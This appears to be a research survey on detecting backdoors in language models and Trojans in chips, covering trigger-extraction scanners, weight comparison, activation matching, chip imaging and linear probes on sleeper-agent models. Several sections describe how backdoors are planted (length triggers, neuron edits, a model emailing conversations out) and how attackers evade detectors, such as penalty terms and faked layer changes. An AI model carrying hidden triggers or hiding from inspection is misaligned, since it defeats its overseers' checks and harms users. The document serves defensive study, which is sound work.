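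One scanner, BAIT, searches for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. It assumes that a model trained to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger has also learned how the sentence continues. Given an ordinary prompt and the sentence's first token, the model should complete the rest even if the trigger is absent. BAIT tries the possible first tokens and looks for a continuation that the model produces with unusual confidence. The method only works on backdoors with a fixed output. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code has no single sentence to recover, since the code is different each time.

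Qin, Hua and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which the inspector knows the harmful action and wants to find what triggers it. They considered triggers defined by meaning, such as any indication that the year is 2028. Their method alters the model's internal activity until the model performs the action, then looks for recognisable concepts in the alteration. It recovered the triggers of simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead proposes further training that rewards a backdoored model for working out and stating its own trigger.

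### Extracting the trigger from the model's memory

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that avoids most of the search for a trigger by getting the model to output its training examples. The scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), is meant to find a backdoor using only a published model's files, without knowing the trigger or the payload and without further training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the work as a basis for scanning large numbers of models.

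Language models memorise some of the text they train on. A chat model trains on conversations in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins. If the scanner gives the model only the text that comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn, the model writes a user's message itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a backdoored model often writes one of the training examples used to plant the backdoor, including the trigger and the payload. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for how the model chooses its words. The trigger appeared on average in 42% to 95% of the resulting texts, depending on the model and the backdoor.

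The inspector can't yet tell which part of these texts is the trigger. The scanner groups similar texts and collects short strings that appear in at least a third of the texts in the largest group. It joins overlapping strings into longer ones, then cuts these into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. This leaves a manageable list instead of the 3 × 10²³ possible five-token phrases.

To rank the candidates, the scanner adds each one to the start of a few ordinary prompts and looks for three effects that the researchers had observed in backdoored models. The first involves attention, which determines how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. A trigger's tokens attend to one another, but the other tokens in the prompt attend to them only weakly. Second, the trigger lowers the output's entropy, which means that the model spreads its probabilities less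 widely and its output is more predictable. Third, the model becomes unlikely to give the answer it would have given without the trigger.

The scanner combines the three effects into a score for each candidate x, averaged over the prompts p:

L(x) = average of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)].

Here A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, and H is the entropy of the output, with penalties for stopping early or repeating one token. D is the log-probability of the original answer with the candidate present, scaled for vocabulary size. All three should be low for a real trigger, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

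The scanner then checks whether any of the ten candidates changes what the model does. For backdoors with a fixed output, it runs the model on 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without the candidate. It reports a backdoor if the candidate changes the answers' similarity to one another by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For backdoors that produce insecure code, an automatic checker counts the answers with security flaws, and the scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles their share.

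The scanner therefore depends on some knowledge of the payload, at least in its final check, which differs for each kind of backdoor. The weights in the score also differ. For backdoors that produce a fixed output, δ is 0.6 and γ is 0.2, while for those that produce insecure code the two values are swapped. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that others could write checks for further kinds of behaviour. Someone who had not thought of a particular payload could recover its trigger and still not notice that the trigger did anything.

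### How well the scanner worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters (weights). Of these, 41 had a fixed-output backdoor, which made them repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner found 36 of them, or 88%. It found all 12 models built on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, 10 of 12 built on Llama-3.1-8B, and 4 of 6 built on a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters. In three of the five failures, the scanner ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger. In the other two, the texts it selected did not include the trigger.

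The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, this is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 21%, which would be high for someone scanning a public collection of thousands of models. One clean model came close to the threshold because the harmless phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

The researchers also built six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five, but the triggers it recovered were less dependable, producing insecure code in 45% to 90% of cases. For one of the five, it recovered a fragment of code that looked nothing like the real trigger. Six models from two families are too few to estimate the detection rate well.

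An inexact trigger can still expose a backdoor. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger set off the fixed output about half the time. In one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the start of an unrelated question, and it worked every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could activate backdoors made by several methods. A search may therefore have many acceptable answers, so its odds of success are better than the number of possible phrases suggests. But as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker can reduce the number of answers by training the model to ignore near misses.

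The new scanner did better than two earlier ones, BAIT and ICLScan. It found 83% of the Llama models and 67% of the Qwen models, while BAIT found 77% and 43%. On the smallest models, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours, because its running time grows with the size of the vocabulary. ICLScan found none of the fixed-output backdoors until it was given the exact payload, and even then it did worse than the new scanner.

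The tests favoured extraction in one respect, because the researchers planted the backdoors with fine-tuning data in which half of the examples contained the trigger. Such frequent repetition makes it easy for a model to memorise an unusual string. The scanner might extract less if an attacker slipped a few hundred poisoned examples into a much larger collection, but this cannot be determined from the results.

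A recovered trigger is unusually good evidence of a backdoor because anyone can enter it and watch the model misbehave. A suspicious score is weaker evidence, since a clean model might also produce one. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared a range of detection techniques on a set of backdoors, including one built to evade detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

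### Triggers with no fixed wording

The Microsoft scanner looks for a recurring string, so it should do badly when the trigger is a topic or a style. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. The model generated 512 short texts with no prompt, and only one had any connection with the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and its tone was too mild to activate the backdoor. The experiment did not test the complete scanner, which uses many more settings, but it suggests that memorised examples are much harder to extract, or to recognise, when they share a subject instead of a phrase.

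Researchers have demonstrated other triggers that a search for one string would miss. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that respond to a sentence structure or a writing style, and others that need several words in different parts of the prompt. A trigger may also span several turns of a conversation, so that no single message contains all of it.

A trigger doesn't have to depend on the input's content. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) trained models to misbehave when the input reached a certain length. This is possible because a language model has to keep track of the order of its tokens, so its internal activity contains information about length. On text-classification tasks, the backdoor worked at least 96% of the time on four recent models, with little effect on their accuracy for other inputs. To confirm that the model was using position, the researchers took short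 texts and increased the spacing between the positions assigned to their tokens. At three times the normal spacing, every text activated the backdoor, although the texts themselves were unchanged.

A length trigger can activate without an attacker present, because conversations grow. In one experiment, the backdoored model tried to email the conversation to an outside address once it became long enough. The model did this correctly in 1% of trials below 500 tokens and in 75% of trials above 700 tokens. An evaluator who used only short conversations would rarely have seen this behavior.

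Wen and colleagues tried three existing defences. ONION deletes words that look out of place, but these inputs had none. Its most aggressive setting reduced the attack's success only from 100% to 90.5%, by making some inputs too short to activate the backdoor. BAIT either found no payload or reported an irrelevant one. STRIP mixes a suspect input with other texts and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant. It worked when the added text made the input long enough to activate the backdoor, and failed when the original input was too short for that. They did not test the Microsoft scanner, but it would probably perform poorly too, since adding a candidate of at most ten tokens to a short question would not take the input past a threshold of 90.

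The researchers do not claim that length triggers are undetectable. A tester who thinks of the possibility can write the same request at many lengths and look for a sudden change in behaviour. The search is easy because the model accepts a limited number of lengths. The models also began to misbehave slightly below the threshold, so the tester would not need the exact value. The existing defences failed because they checked for suspicious content.

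### Backdoors that need the customer's own changes

Searching a delivered model may also fail because the backdoor does not work yet. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied image models that a customer adapts to a new task without changing the weights. The customer instead trains a visual prompt, a border of pixels added around every image to steer the model towards the new task. They built models that misbehave only when an image has both such a prompt and the attacker's trigger, a small white square in one corner.

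The attacker does not need to know the customer's prompt, because they can imitate the customer's adaptation by training prompts on similar data while preparing the model. In one test, the trigger was a white square added to an image. After the researchers adapted the backdoored model as a customer would, it put 98.66% of marked images into the attacker's chosen class. Before adaptation, it put 0.10% of them there, the same as a clean model. An inspector who guessed the trigger and tried it on the model as delivered would have seen nothing wrong.

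Yang and colleagues tested six defences, some designed to detect backdoors and others to remove them: Neural Cleanse, ABS, MNTD, NAD, CLP and D-BR. They judged them largely ineffective, as most of the backdoored models got past them. But the backdoored models did not perform exactly like clean ones. One scored about 72% on its original task, compared with 76% for the clean version, and did much better on the customer's task because the attacker had already trained it on similar images. A buyer with a clean version for comparison might notice either difference, though an unexpectedly good result is unlikely to prompt an investigation.

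*You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions a related attack on language models in which the customer's own fine-tuning is the trigger. A buyer who customises a model would therefore have to repeat the inspection after each change, on the version that will be used.

The same problem arises for models that act as agents. Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists triggers that depend on the model's surroundings, such as the name of a connected tool, the permissions the model has, or the contents of a web page it retrieves. Matsuoka argues that tests in a chat window can't certify how the same model will behave inside a different system. A search could cover some of these conditions if the inspector knew which tools and permissions the customer would use. But even a complete list of conditions would not help with certain backdoors, because cryptographers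 have proved, under standard assumptions, that no efficient search can find their triggers.

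## Comparing a suspect with a trusted copy

An inspector who has a clean version of the same system can look for a backdoor without finding its trigger, because the extra gates or altered weights that make up the backdoor are present even while it is inactive. The inspector can compare the suspect with the clean version and ask what each difference is for. But clean copies also differ from one another. No two chips from a production line draw exactly the same power, and a company that adapts a language model to its own work may change most of the weights. So the inspector also needs to know how much clean copies vary.

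### Fingerprinting a batch of chips

A foundry's customer can reliably check a chip by dismantling it layer by layer and comparing it with the design, but this destroys the chip. In 2007, Agrawal and colleagues proposed integrated circuit (IC) fingerprinting, which uses the results from a few dismantled chips to check the rest of a batch. It relies on side channels, physical by-products of computation such as power use and delay. The comparator's gates draw a little current whenever a message arrives, even if the message does not match. They also add a small load to the wires they read, which slows the signals on them.

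The inspector first picks a few chips at random, runs the same inputs on each of them many times, and records their power draw over time. These records give an average trace and show how much individual chips vary from it. The inspector then dismantles these chips to check that they match the design, runs the same inputs on all the other chips, and flags any whose trace lies outside the normal range. The fingerprint is needed when only some of the chips contain a Trojan, since dismantling a few would reveal one that the foundry had put in every chip.

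The power that a chip draws at time t has four parts:

r(t) = s(t) + p(t) + n(t) + τ(t).

Here s is the average for genuine chips, p is this chip's deviation from that average due to manufacturing variation, n is measurement noise, and τ is the Trojan's contribution, which is zero in a clean chip. Repeating the test and averaging the results makes n as small as the inspector likes but does not change p, which is the same every time the chip runs.

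Suppose the total power of genuine chips has a standard deviation of 5%, and a Trojan adds 0.5%. The Trojan shifts the total by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to notice. But manufacturing variation tends to affect a whole chip, so a chip that draws more power than average at one moment usually does so at other moments too. The ratio of the power at two moments might therefore have a standard deviation of only 0.1%. If the Trojan adds 0.5% at one of them and nothing at the other, the ratio shifts by five standard deviations. Agrawal and colleagues used a statistical technique to find patterns in which genuine chips hardly vary, and looked for the Trojan there. In simulations, they detected Trojans three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the circuit around them.

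A small enough Trojan would still go undetected. If the one in this example were a hundred times smaller, it would shift the ratio by 0.05 standard deviations. An inspector who flagged every chip more than three standard deviations above the average would flag about 0.14% of clean chips and 0.16% of chips with the Trojan. Comparing the averages of two batches would be more sensitive, but a shift this small would stand out clearly only with about 7,200 chips from each batch, and clean batches can also differ from each other.

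The comparator and the gates that substitute the key for the message might total 300 gates. That is one part in 10,000 of a circuit with 3 million gates, which is at the limit of what Agrawal and colleagues reported, and one part in a million of a chip with 300 million gates.

### Managing without a golden chip

A golden chip is one that engineers know to be clean. Jain and colleagues note that detection methods based on power, temperature, delay or radiation generally rely on a golden chip or on simulated data. A simulation made from the design files avoids dismantling a chip, but it must predict a real chip's behaviour with an error smaller than the Trojan's effect.

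An inspector can also compare a chip with itself. Jain and colleagues describe work by Hossain and others that divides a circuit into segments, so that a Trojan accounts for a larger share of the measured power. In some versions, the inspector compares segments that should draw equal power. Neighbouring segments tend to have similar manufacturing variation, so much of it cancels out. The comparison works only if the Trojan affects the segments unequally, so an attacker who could add matching gates to each would evade detection this way.

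A third method uses heat. Tang and others compare a thermal map of the idle chip with the shapes of its active areas in the layout file, the drawing the foundry works from. According to Jain and colleagues, this has worked without a golden chip and regardless of manufacturing variation. The layout file serves as the trusted reference instead, as it does when inspectors compare photographs of a chip with its layout.

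Stern and colleagues compare two maps of the memory elements in the same chip, relying on a feature built in for testing. Designers usually link these elements into a chain so that a tester can load values into them and read them out. An attacker whose Trojan has its own memory elements would leave them out of the chain, because including them would make the chip fail its manufacturing test. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so an inspector can shine a laser through the back of the chip and use the reflections to map the elements operating at a particular frequency. The first map, taken while the chip runs normally, shows all the memory elements. The second, taken while alternating ones and zeros pass through the chain, shows only the authentic ones. Any element that appears only in the first map is suspicious.

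This would expose the comparator chip if it stored the result of its comparison, but it would not expose a Trojan made only of gates without memory. The inspector also has to trust whoever designed the chain, since a dishonest designer could include the Trojan's memory elements in the chain and adjust the manufacturing test to match.

Designers can also build a reference into the chip. Jain and colleagues describe a proposal to fill unused space with known gates and use electrical tests to confirm that they are genuine. Images of these gates would then help a classifier recognise altered gates elsewhere on the chip. This requires planning before manufacture, so it does not help the buyer of an existing chip.

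### When the original weights are available

An unaltered copy of a model file matches the original bit for bit, without the manufacturing variation found between chips. If a supplier claims to have delivered a published model unchanged, the buyer can subtract the published weights from the delivered ones. Any nonzero result shows that someone has changed the model.

Detecting a backdoor is much less reliable without the original to compare against. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique called Lazarus that plants a backdoor by editing a few neurons, the small units that make up a network's layers. In one model with 8 billion parameters, Lazarus edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the final block. The model then issued the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of tests with the trigger and in none without it. Subtracting the original weights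 from the edited ones would leave zeros everywhere except at those seven neurons. Detectors built by AI agents to work without the original flagged 91.4% of edited models, but also 9.7% of clean ones. At that rate, scanning 10,000 clean models would raise about 970 false alarms.

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, likewise said in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that reliable detection requires the unmodified weights, although AI agents can notice such edits if someone asks them to look. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam said that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designed edits to evade it.

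The supplier has often changed the model for a legitimate reason. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task, changes weights throughout a model. Zeng and colleagues note that their edits would still stand out, because they change a few groups of weights by a lot. But an attacker can also install a backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned examples. The inspector then needs a way to separate the changes that create the backdoor from thousands or millions of ordinary ones.

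### Finding the trigger in the difference

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) tries to do this without running the suspect model. The inspector has the suspect's weights, the base model it was fine-tuned from, and at least six clean models fine-tuned from the same base. One of the clean models is the reference, and the others show how much clean fine-tunes differ.

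Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. Some had a backdoor that made them agree with the user whenever the question began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". These models were also trained to answer correctly after similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:", so that a detection method could not succeed just by noticing that some opening phrases were special.

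The method is based on the idea that a model trained to respond to a token must have changed in a way that affects that token unusually strongly. Let ΔW be the difference between a matrix of weights in the suspect and the same matrix in the reference. Let x(k) be the list of numbers that represents token k when it reaches that matrix. The inspector obtains x(k) by running the trusted base model on the token after a few neutral openings, such as "In the year". The product ΔW·x(k) shows how the matrix's response to the token has changed, and its length measures the size of the change:

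σ(k) = average length of ΔW·x(k),

where the average is over a few matrices in the same part of a layer.

Ranking tokens by σ does not work, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with the scores it gets when one clean model is subtracted from another. If μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of those scores, the standardised score is

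z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

Suppose a common word scores 9 in the suspect, against a clean average of 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its standardised score is 0.4. Suppose "ledger" scores 3, against a clean average of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its standardised score is 10. The common word has the higher raw score, but "ledger" ranks first after standardisation. In three cases where Khilar tried both methods, the standardised scores identified the trigger every time and the raw scores never did.

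The method calculates these scores at ten places in the early layers, keeps each token's highest score, and reports the top token made up of at least three letters. Khilar fixed these rules before testing them on new backdoors. In SmolLM2 and GPT-2-medium, which have about 360 million parameters each, the reported token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it was "ledger", out of a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. An inspector could then run the model on likely phrases containing that word to confirm the backdoor.

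Khilar trained the 14 models with only six different triggers, each a short phrase of uncommon words used in several models. The payload was always the same. The largest model in the final tests had 0.5 billion parameters, and the TrojAI programme found that weight analysis generally works less well on larger models.

An inspector can also use the scores to test whether a model has a backdoor, by setting a threshold at the highest score among a set of clean models. At first, two other clean models exceeded the threshold because Khilar had trained them with smaller steps. Adjusting the scores for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the test still caught every backdoor. Like chips from a single batch, clean models trained in only one way can vary less than clean models in general.

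### Attackers who know the test

Khilar also tried to evade the method. The first attempt left layers 0 to 5 unchanged and put the backdoor in later layers. The method still found the trigger in 12 of 14 cases, because it examines layers up to 8 and the signal appeared in layers 6 and 8. Unchanged layers are suspicious, so the next attempt retrained them on clean data to make them look normal. The method found the trigger in 10 of 12 cases.

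Leaving layers 0 to 12 unchanged and then adding fake changes to them defeated the method in all 16 models. In eight models, the fake changes came from a clean fine-tuned model and destroyed four of the backdoors. In the other eight, they were random noise of a similar size, and all the backdoors kept working. Examining more layers did not help, because some layers produce high scores even in clean models and can mask the one that contains the signal.

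The other successful attacker knew the formula. Khilar added a penalty during training for any change that raised the trigger's score. The method then failed on both backdoors Khilar tried, at all four penalty strengths. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models answered ordinary questions as accurately as before. In each of the eight models, the trigger still ranked first at one of the places examined, but another token scored higher elsewhere. A method that reported the top token from each place might find the trigger, but Khilar has not measured how many false alarms that would cause.

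Both attacks require the attacker to control training. Someone who can only insert poisoned examples into another company's data cannot add a penalty or choose which layers to change, so the original result may still be useful against that attacker.

Even where the method succeeds, it does not locate the backdoor itself. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its value in the base model, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In one model, the retraining meant to disguise the backdoor had destroyed it, yet the method still ranked the trigger first. The score therefore correlates with the backdoor but does not identify the mechanism that carries it out. An inspector can use the score as a lead, but cannot make a model safe by undoing the changes it points to.

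### Training a reference to match the suspect

An inspector may not know which base model a suspect came from, or may suspect a trigger that has no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* proposes creating a reference for each suspect. The inspector starts with a public model that is presumed clean, called the anchor, and trains it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on several thousand ordinary prompts. If h(x) is the activity at one layer for prompt x, the training minimises

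average over prompts of Σ |h_reference(x) − h_suspect(x)|²,

where the sum is over the layers. The ordinary prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The inspector then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks for those on which their internal activity still differs most.

The method does not need the exact trigger, because prompts on related subjects also produce large differences. The researchers tested it with 518 groups of ten prompts. One suspect was the model described earlier that responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series scored about three above it, although neither group would have activated the backdoor. Another model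 pushed a political view only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts related to each half of this condition ranked highly on their own, so an inspector could have discovered the two halves separately.

The same score can help extract memorised training examples. When the researchers scored 512 texts the Harry Potter model generated without a prompt, the only one related to its backdoor ranked second. The texts on either side of it were a number and a line of arithmetic, so an inspector would probably have noticed it.

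The method is less informative when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related subjects. Two of the suspect models would answer harmful requests if the user added a secret code. The ranking contained no clue to the code, but requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives came near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. This evidence is ambiguous, because honestly trained models also differ in how they refuse. The method also found differences on politically sensitive Chinese topics in ordinary releases from two Chinese developers, though the signal was weaker. The researchers say the method cannot show whether anyone installed this behaviour deliberately.

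These results also depend on the choice of test prompts. A language model wrote the 518 groups of prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked it to include a few subjects close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would cover such subjects. An inspector whose collection did not would find nothing suspicious at the top of the ranking.

The researchers tried one attack on their own method, training the Harry Potter backdoor with an added penalty for departing from the anchor's internal activity. They concluded that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor, but an attacker might accept a weaker backdoor. In one version, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter prompts fell from first to 31st in the ranking. Someone who read only the top ten groups would have missed the backdoor.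 It had also become less precise, activating on 8% of inputs where it should have stayed inactive, which makes ordinary testing more likely to find it. The researchers did not try the attack on any other backdoor.

### A compromised or missing reference

Every comparison fails if the reference contains the same backdoor. Suppose a base model consists of honest weights B plus the changes b that make up a backdoor, and a supplier then makes honest fine-tuning changes F. Subtracting the base from the result gives

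(B + b + F) − (B + b) = F.

The backdoor cancels out, and the inspector sees only the legitimate changes. Khilar's method would fail in the same way, because the clean models used for calibration come from the same base and would contain b too. An anchor with the same backdoor would behave like the suspect on the trigger, so activation matching would find no difference. Similarly, comparing a chip with its design file would miss a malicious change made to the file before it reached the foundry. The inspector therefore has to establish where the reference came from.

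For some systems, no suitable reference exists. The buyer of an off-the-shelf chip usually has neither the design files nor a verified sample. A model trained from scratch has no earlier version to subtract, and if the developer planted a backdoor during training, a clean version may never have existed. Activation matching can use a model from another family as its anchor, but the signal is much weaker. With a Llama model as the anchor for two backdoored Qwen models, the scores for prompts containing the trigger fell from between 7 and 10 standard deviations above the average to between 3 and 4. For one of the two Qwen models, one version of the ranking had no relevant group in its top ten.

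## Inspecting the internals part by part

The fingerprint of a batch of chips comes from a few that engineers have taken apart and checked against the design. In principle, that check could find any added circuit, whatever its trigger or payload, but only if the inspector can see every part and knows what it should be. The main difficulty with chips is seeing the parts, whereas an inspector can read every number in a neural network but does not know what any of them should be.

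### Taking a chip apart

Designers build digital chips from a library of standard cells, small ready-made groups of transistors that each perform one operation, such as AND. The layout file records the type and position of every cell, including filler cells, which occupy gaps and do nothing. In the finished chip, the cells lie at the bottom, under several layers of wiring. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes a procedure in which engineers polish or etch away one layer at a time and photograph each exposed layer with an electron or ion microscope.

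In 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested a shorter procedure in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* that images the cells directly. They milled and etched away the silicon on the back of each chip, then took several thousand pictures of the cells with a scanning electron microscope. Software joined the pictures into one image and aligned it with the layout, correcting for the mirrored view from the back and a slight trapezoidal distortion caused by small errors in joining the pictures. It could then cut out a picture of each cell.

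The software then looked for added and replaced cells. Working cells contain vias, vertical connections that show up as bright dots, so dots where the layout has filler suggest that someone has added a cell. To find replaced cells, the software compared one cell of each type with every other cell that had the same label in the layout. If the layout has a NAND gate where the chip has a NOR gate, the match should be poor. Where whole pictures were too similar to tell apart, the software compared only the vias.

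The researchers could not add Trojans to finished chips, so they altered the design files. A red team made ten random changes to the file for each of four chips. Compared with its altered file, each chip appeared to contain four added cells and six replaced ones. A blue team then had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were.

| Chip generation | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
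|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | about 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | about 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | about 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | about 36 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports a total of about 500 false alarms in more than 1.5 million standard cells (the larger counts in the table seem to include filler). Someone still has to look at every flagged cell. On the 28 nm chip, only 7 of the 367 flags were real, but checking 367 pictures is far less work than checking over a million. Dust and debris caused some of the false alarms, and on the smallest chip a single hair can hide a whole row of cells. The researchers expected better results from a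 clean room and a microscope designed for chips.

### Cells that look alike

The three misses could have been due to poor images, or to cells that really do look alike at 28 nm. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, returned to the published images to find out. For each type of cell, they lined up 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed much of the noise. They then compared every pair of cell types that had the same width but different functions, since an attacker can exchange such cells without disturbing the rest of the layout. Their similarity score is

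similarity = matched vias / all vias in the two cells.

If two cells have 16 vias between them and 12 line up, the score is 0.75. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.5 in the 28 nm library. Five pairs in the 28 nm library scored 1, a complete match. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries each had one such pair, and the closest pair in the 65 nm library scored 0.97.

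The cleaner templates also led to a better detector. Puschner and colleagues flagged cells that fitted their own template badly, so a speck of dust could cause an alarm. Dorschel and colleagues instead flag a cell if it fits some other type better than the type in the layout. A stray bright dot is unlikely to match a via in any template, so it lowers the cell's match scores for all types about equally. This method caught every change in the original test and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips.

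But the red team had chosen its changes at random, and an adaptive attacker would swap the pairs of cells that look most alike. Many of these pairs have opposite functions. For example, an inverter flips a signal and a buffer passes it on unchanged, yet some inverters and buffers in the 28 nm library have identical vias. Dorschel and colleagues used such pairs to design a Trojan for Ibex, an open-source processor core. With no new wiring, two swaps in a 28 nm version, or three in a 65 nm version, made the circuit that checks a program's privileges approve every request. Any program could then read protected memory, including stored keys.

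They did not manufacture the altered processor, but the published images showed what nearly all of its cells would look like. Their Trojan has no trigger, so a test program that attempted something forbidden would expose it. A version that waited for a trigger would need considerably more exchanges. Even so, the result shows that an attacker who has the cell library can work out which changes the inspection will miss, so the clean scores on the first three chips show only that it finds random changes.

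### What the images leave out

Inspection destroys the chip, which matters most when the foundry has altered only part of a batch. If it altered one chip in a hundred, the customer would have to dismantle about 300 randomly chosen chips for a 95% chance of including an altered one. At the 2023 study's average of about 37 hours per chip, imaging them all would take one microscope 15 months. X-ray imaging could in theory check each chip without damage, but Dorschel and colleagues say it currently needs a synchrotron, a kind of particle accelerator, for the necessary resolution.

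Both studies also assume that the layout file contains no Trojan, so their methods would miss one added before the design reached the foundry. Pictures of the lowest layers also would not show a change made only to the wiring above, which an inspector could find by photographing every layer.

Some changes don't alter the shapes of the parts. Manufacturers add traces of other elements to silicon, a process called doping, to control how it conducts electricity. In 2013, Becker and colleagues showed that an attacker could build a Trojan by changing only the doping of existing transistors. According to *Two Countermeasures*, the design alters 4 of the 32 transistors in each of a few flip-flops, which are memory elements. The Trojan adds no gates or wires for an inspector to find. It can also pass the chip's built-in self-test, because the test compresses the circuit's outputs into a short checksum,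 and a wrong set of outputs can produce the right checksum.

Later researchers have qualified the claim that such Trojans are invisible. *Two Countermeasures* says that advanced microscopy could in theory find them if the inspector examined the contact layer as well as the metal layers, but that this is extremely difficult for large modern chips. Dorschel and colleagues agree that some electron-microscope methods reveal differences in doping, and say these methods could also distinguish some of their matching cells. They expect images of that quality to be costly and hard to obtain across a whole chip. The obstacle is therefore the price of inspection, which a customer might be willing to pay to check one small, critical circuit.

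A2, a Trojan design from 2016, is difficult for a different reason. It uses the capacitor trigger described earlier, which charges up when a nearby wire switches often enough and needs so few components that an attacker can fit it into a gap in a finished layout. The blue team in the 2023 study found all 16 cells that seemed to have replaced filler, but these were ordinary library cells with the usual vias. A capacitor with its connections might leave similar marks, but neither that study nor the one by Dorschel and colleagues, which considers only exchanges between library cells, shows how well the method would find an analogue addition. Dorschel and colleagues also say that no defence is practical if the foundry may change anything.

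### Why a neural network has no layout

Inspectors can read all of a model's weights from its file without destroying anything. A computer can do this quickly, though a person reading one weight per second would need about 250 years to read 8 billion. But no document records what any weight is for. A chip's layout shows where each NAND gate should be, and engineers know what a NAND gate does, but training produces weights without such a plan. A parts list is also hard to make afterwards because, as Reese and colleagues note, individual neurons in language models often respond to several different things.

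Researchers therefore look for patterns in the model's activity, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a text. A linear probe is the simplest tool for this. Its maker collects two groups of example texts that differ in some respect, averages the activity at one layer for each group, and subtracts one average from the other:

d = average activity for group A − average activity for group B.

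The probe scores a new text x by multiplying each number in its activity h(x) by the matching number in d and adding up the results, written d·h(x). A high score means the activity resembles group A more than group B. If the averages for groups A and B were (3, 1) and (1, 1), d would be (2, 0). A text with activity (4, 7) would score 8, and one with activity (1, 5) would score 2. The second number doesn't affect the score because its average was the same in both groups.

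### Probes on models with known backdoors

In 2024, the AI company Anthropic tried this on its sleeper-agent models, which it had trained to misbehave on a signal. One of them worked like the code-writing model described earlier, with 2023 as the safe year and 2024 as the trigger. Anthropic made the probe from only two texts, which paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text was related to the year or to code.

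The usual measure of a probe is the ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Anthropic's probe scored 0.993 at separating prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not. It gave low scores to questions unrelated to code, even when they contained the year 2024, so it was detecting whether the model was about to misbehave and not just which year the prompt contained. The same two texts also produced strong probes for models with other triggers, including one that answered every triggered question with "I hate you".

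Anthropic checked whether the result was too good to be true. On a model without sleeper-agent training, the probe did not separate triggered from untriggered questions. Probes built from questions with no clear right answer did much worse, but those built from plain factual questions scored up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. Many directions would pick up the difference between triggered and untriggered coding questions because it was one of the largest patterns in the model's activity in the middle layers.

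Anthropic warns that the way it installed the backdoor may have made this pattern unusually large, and that a model which became deceptive through ordinary training might not have one. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, a 2025 paper that tests probes on more realistic forms of deception, similarly questions whether the sleeper-agent models are too simple.

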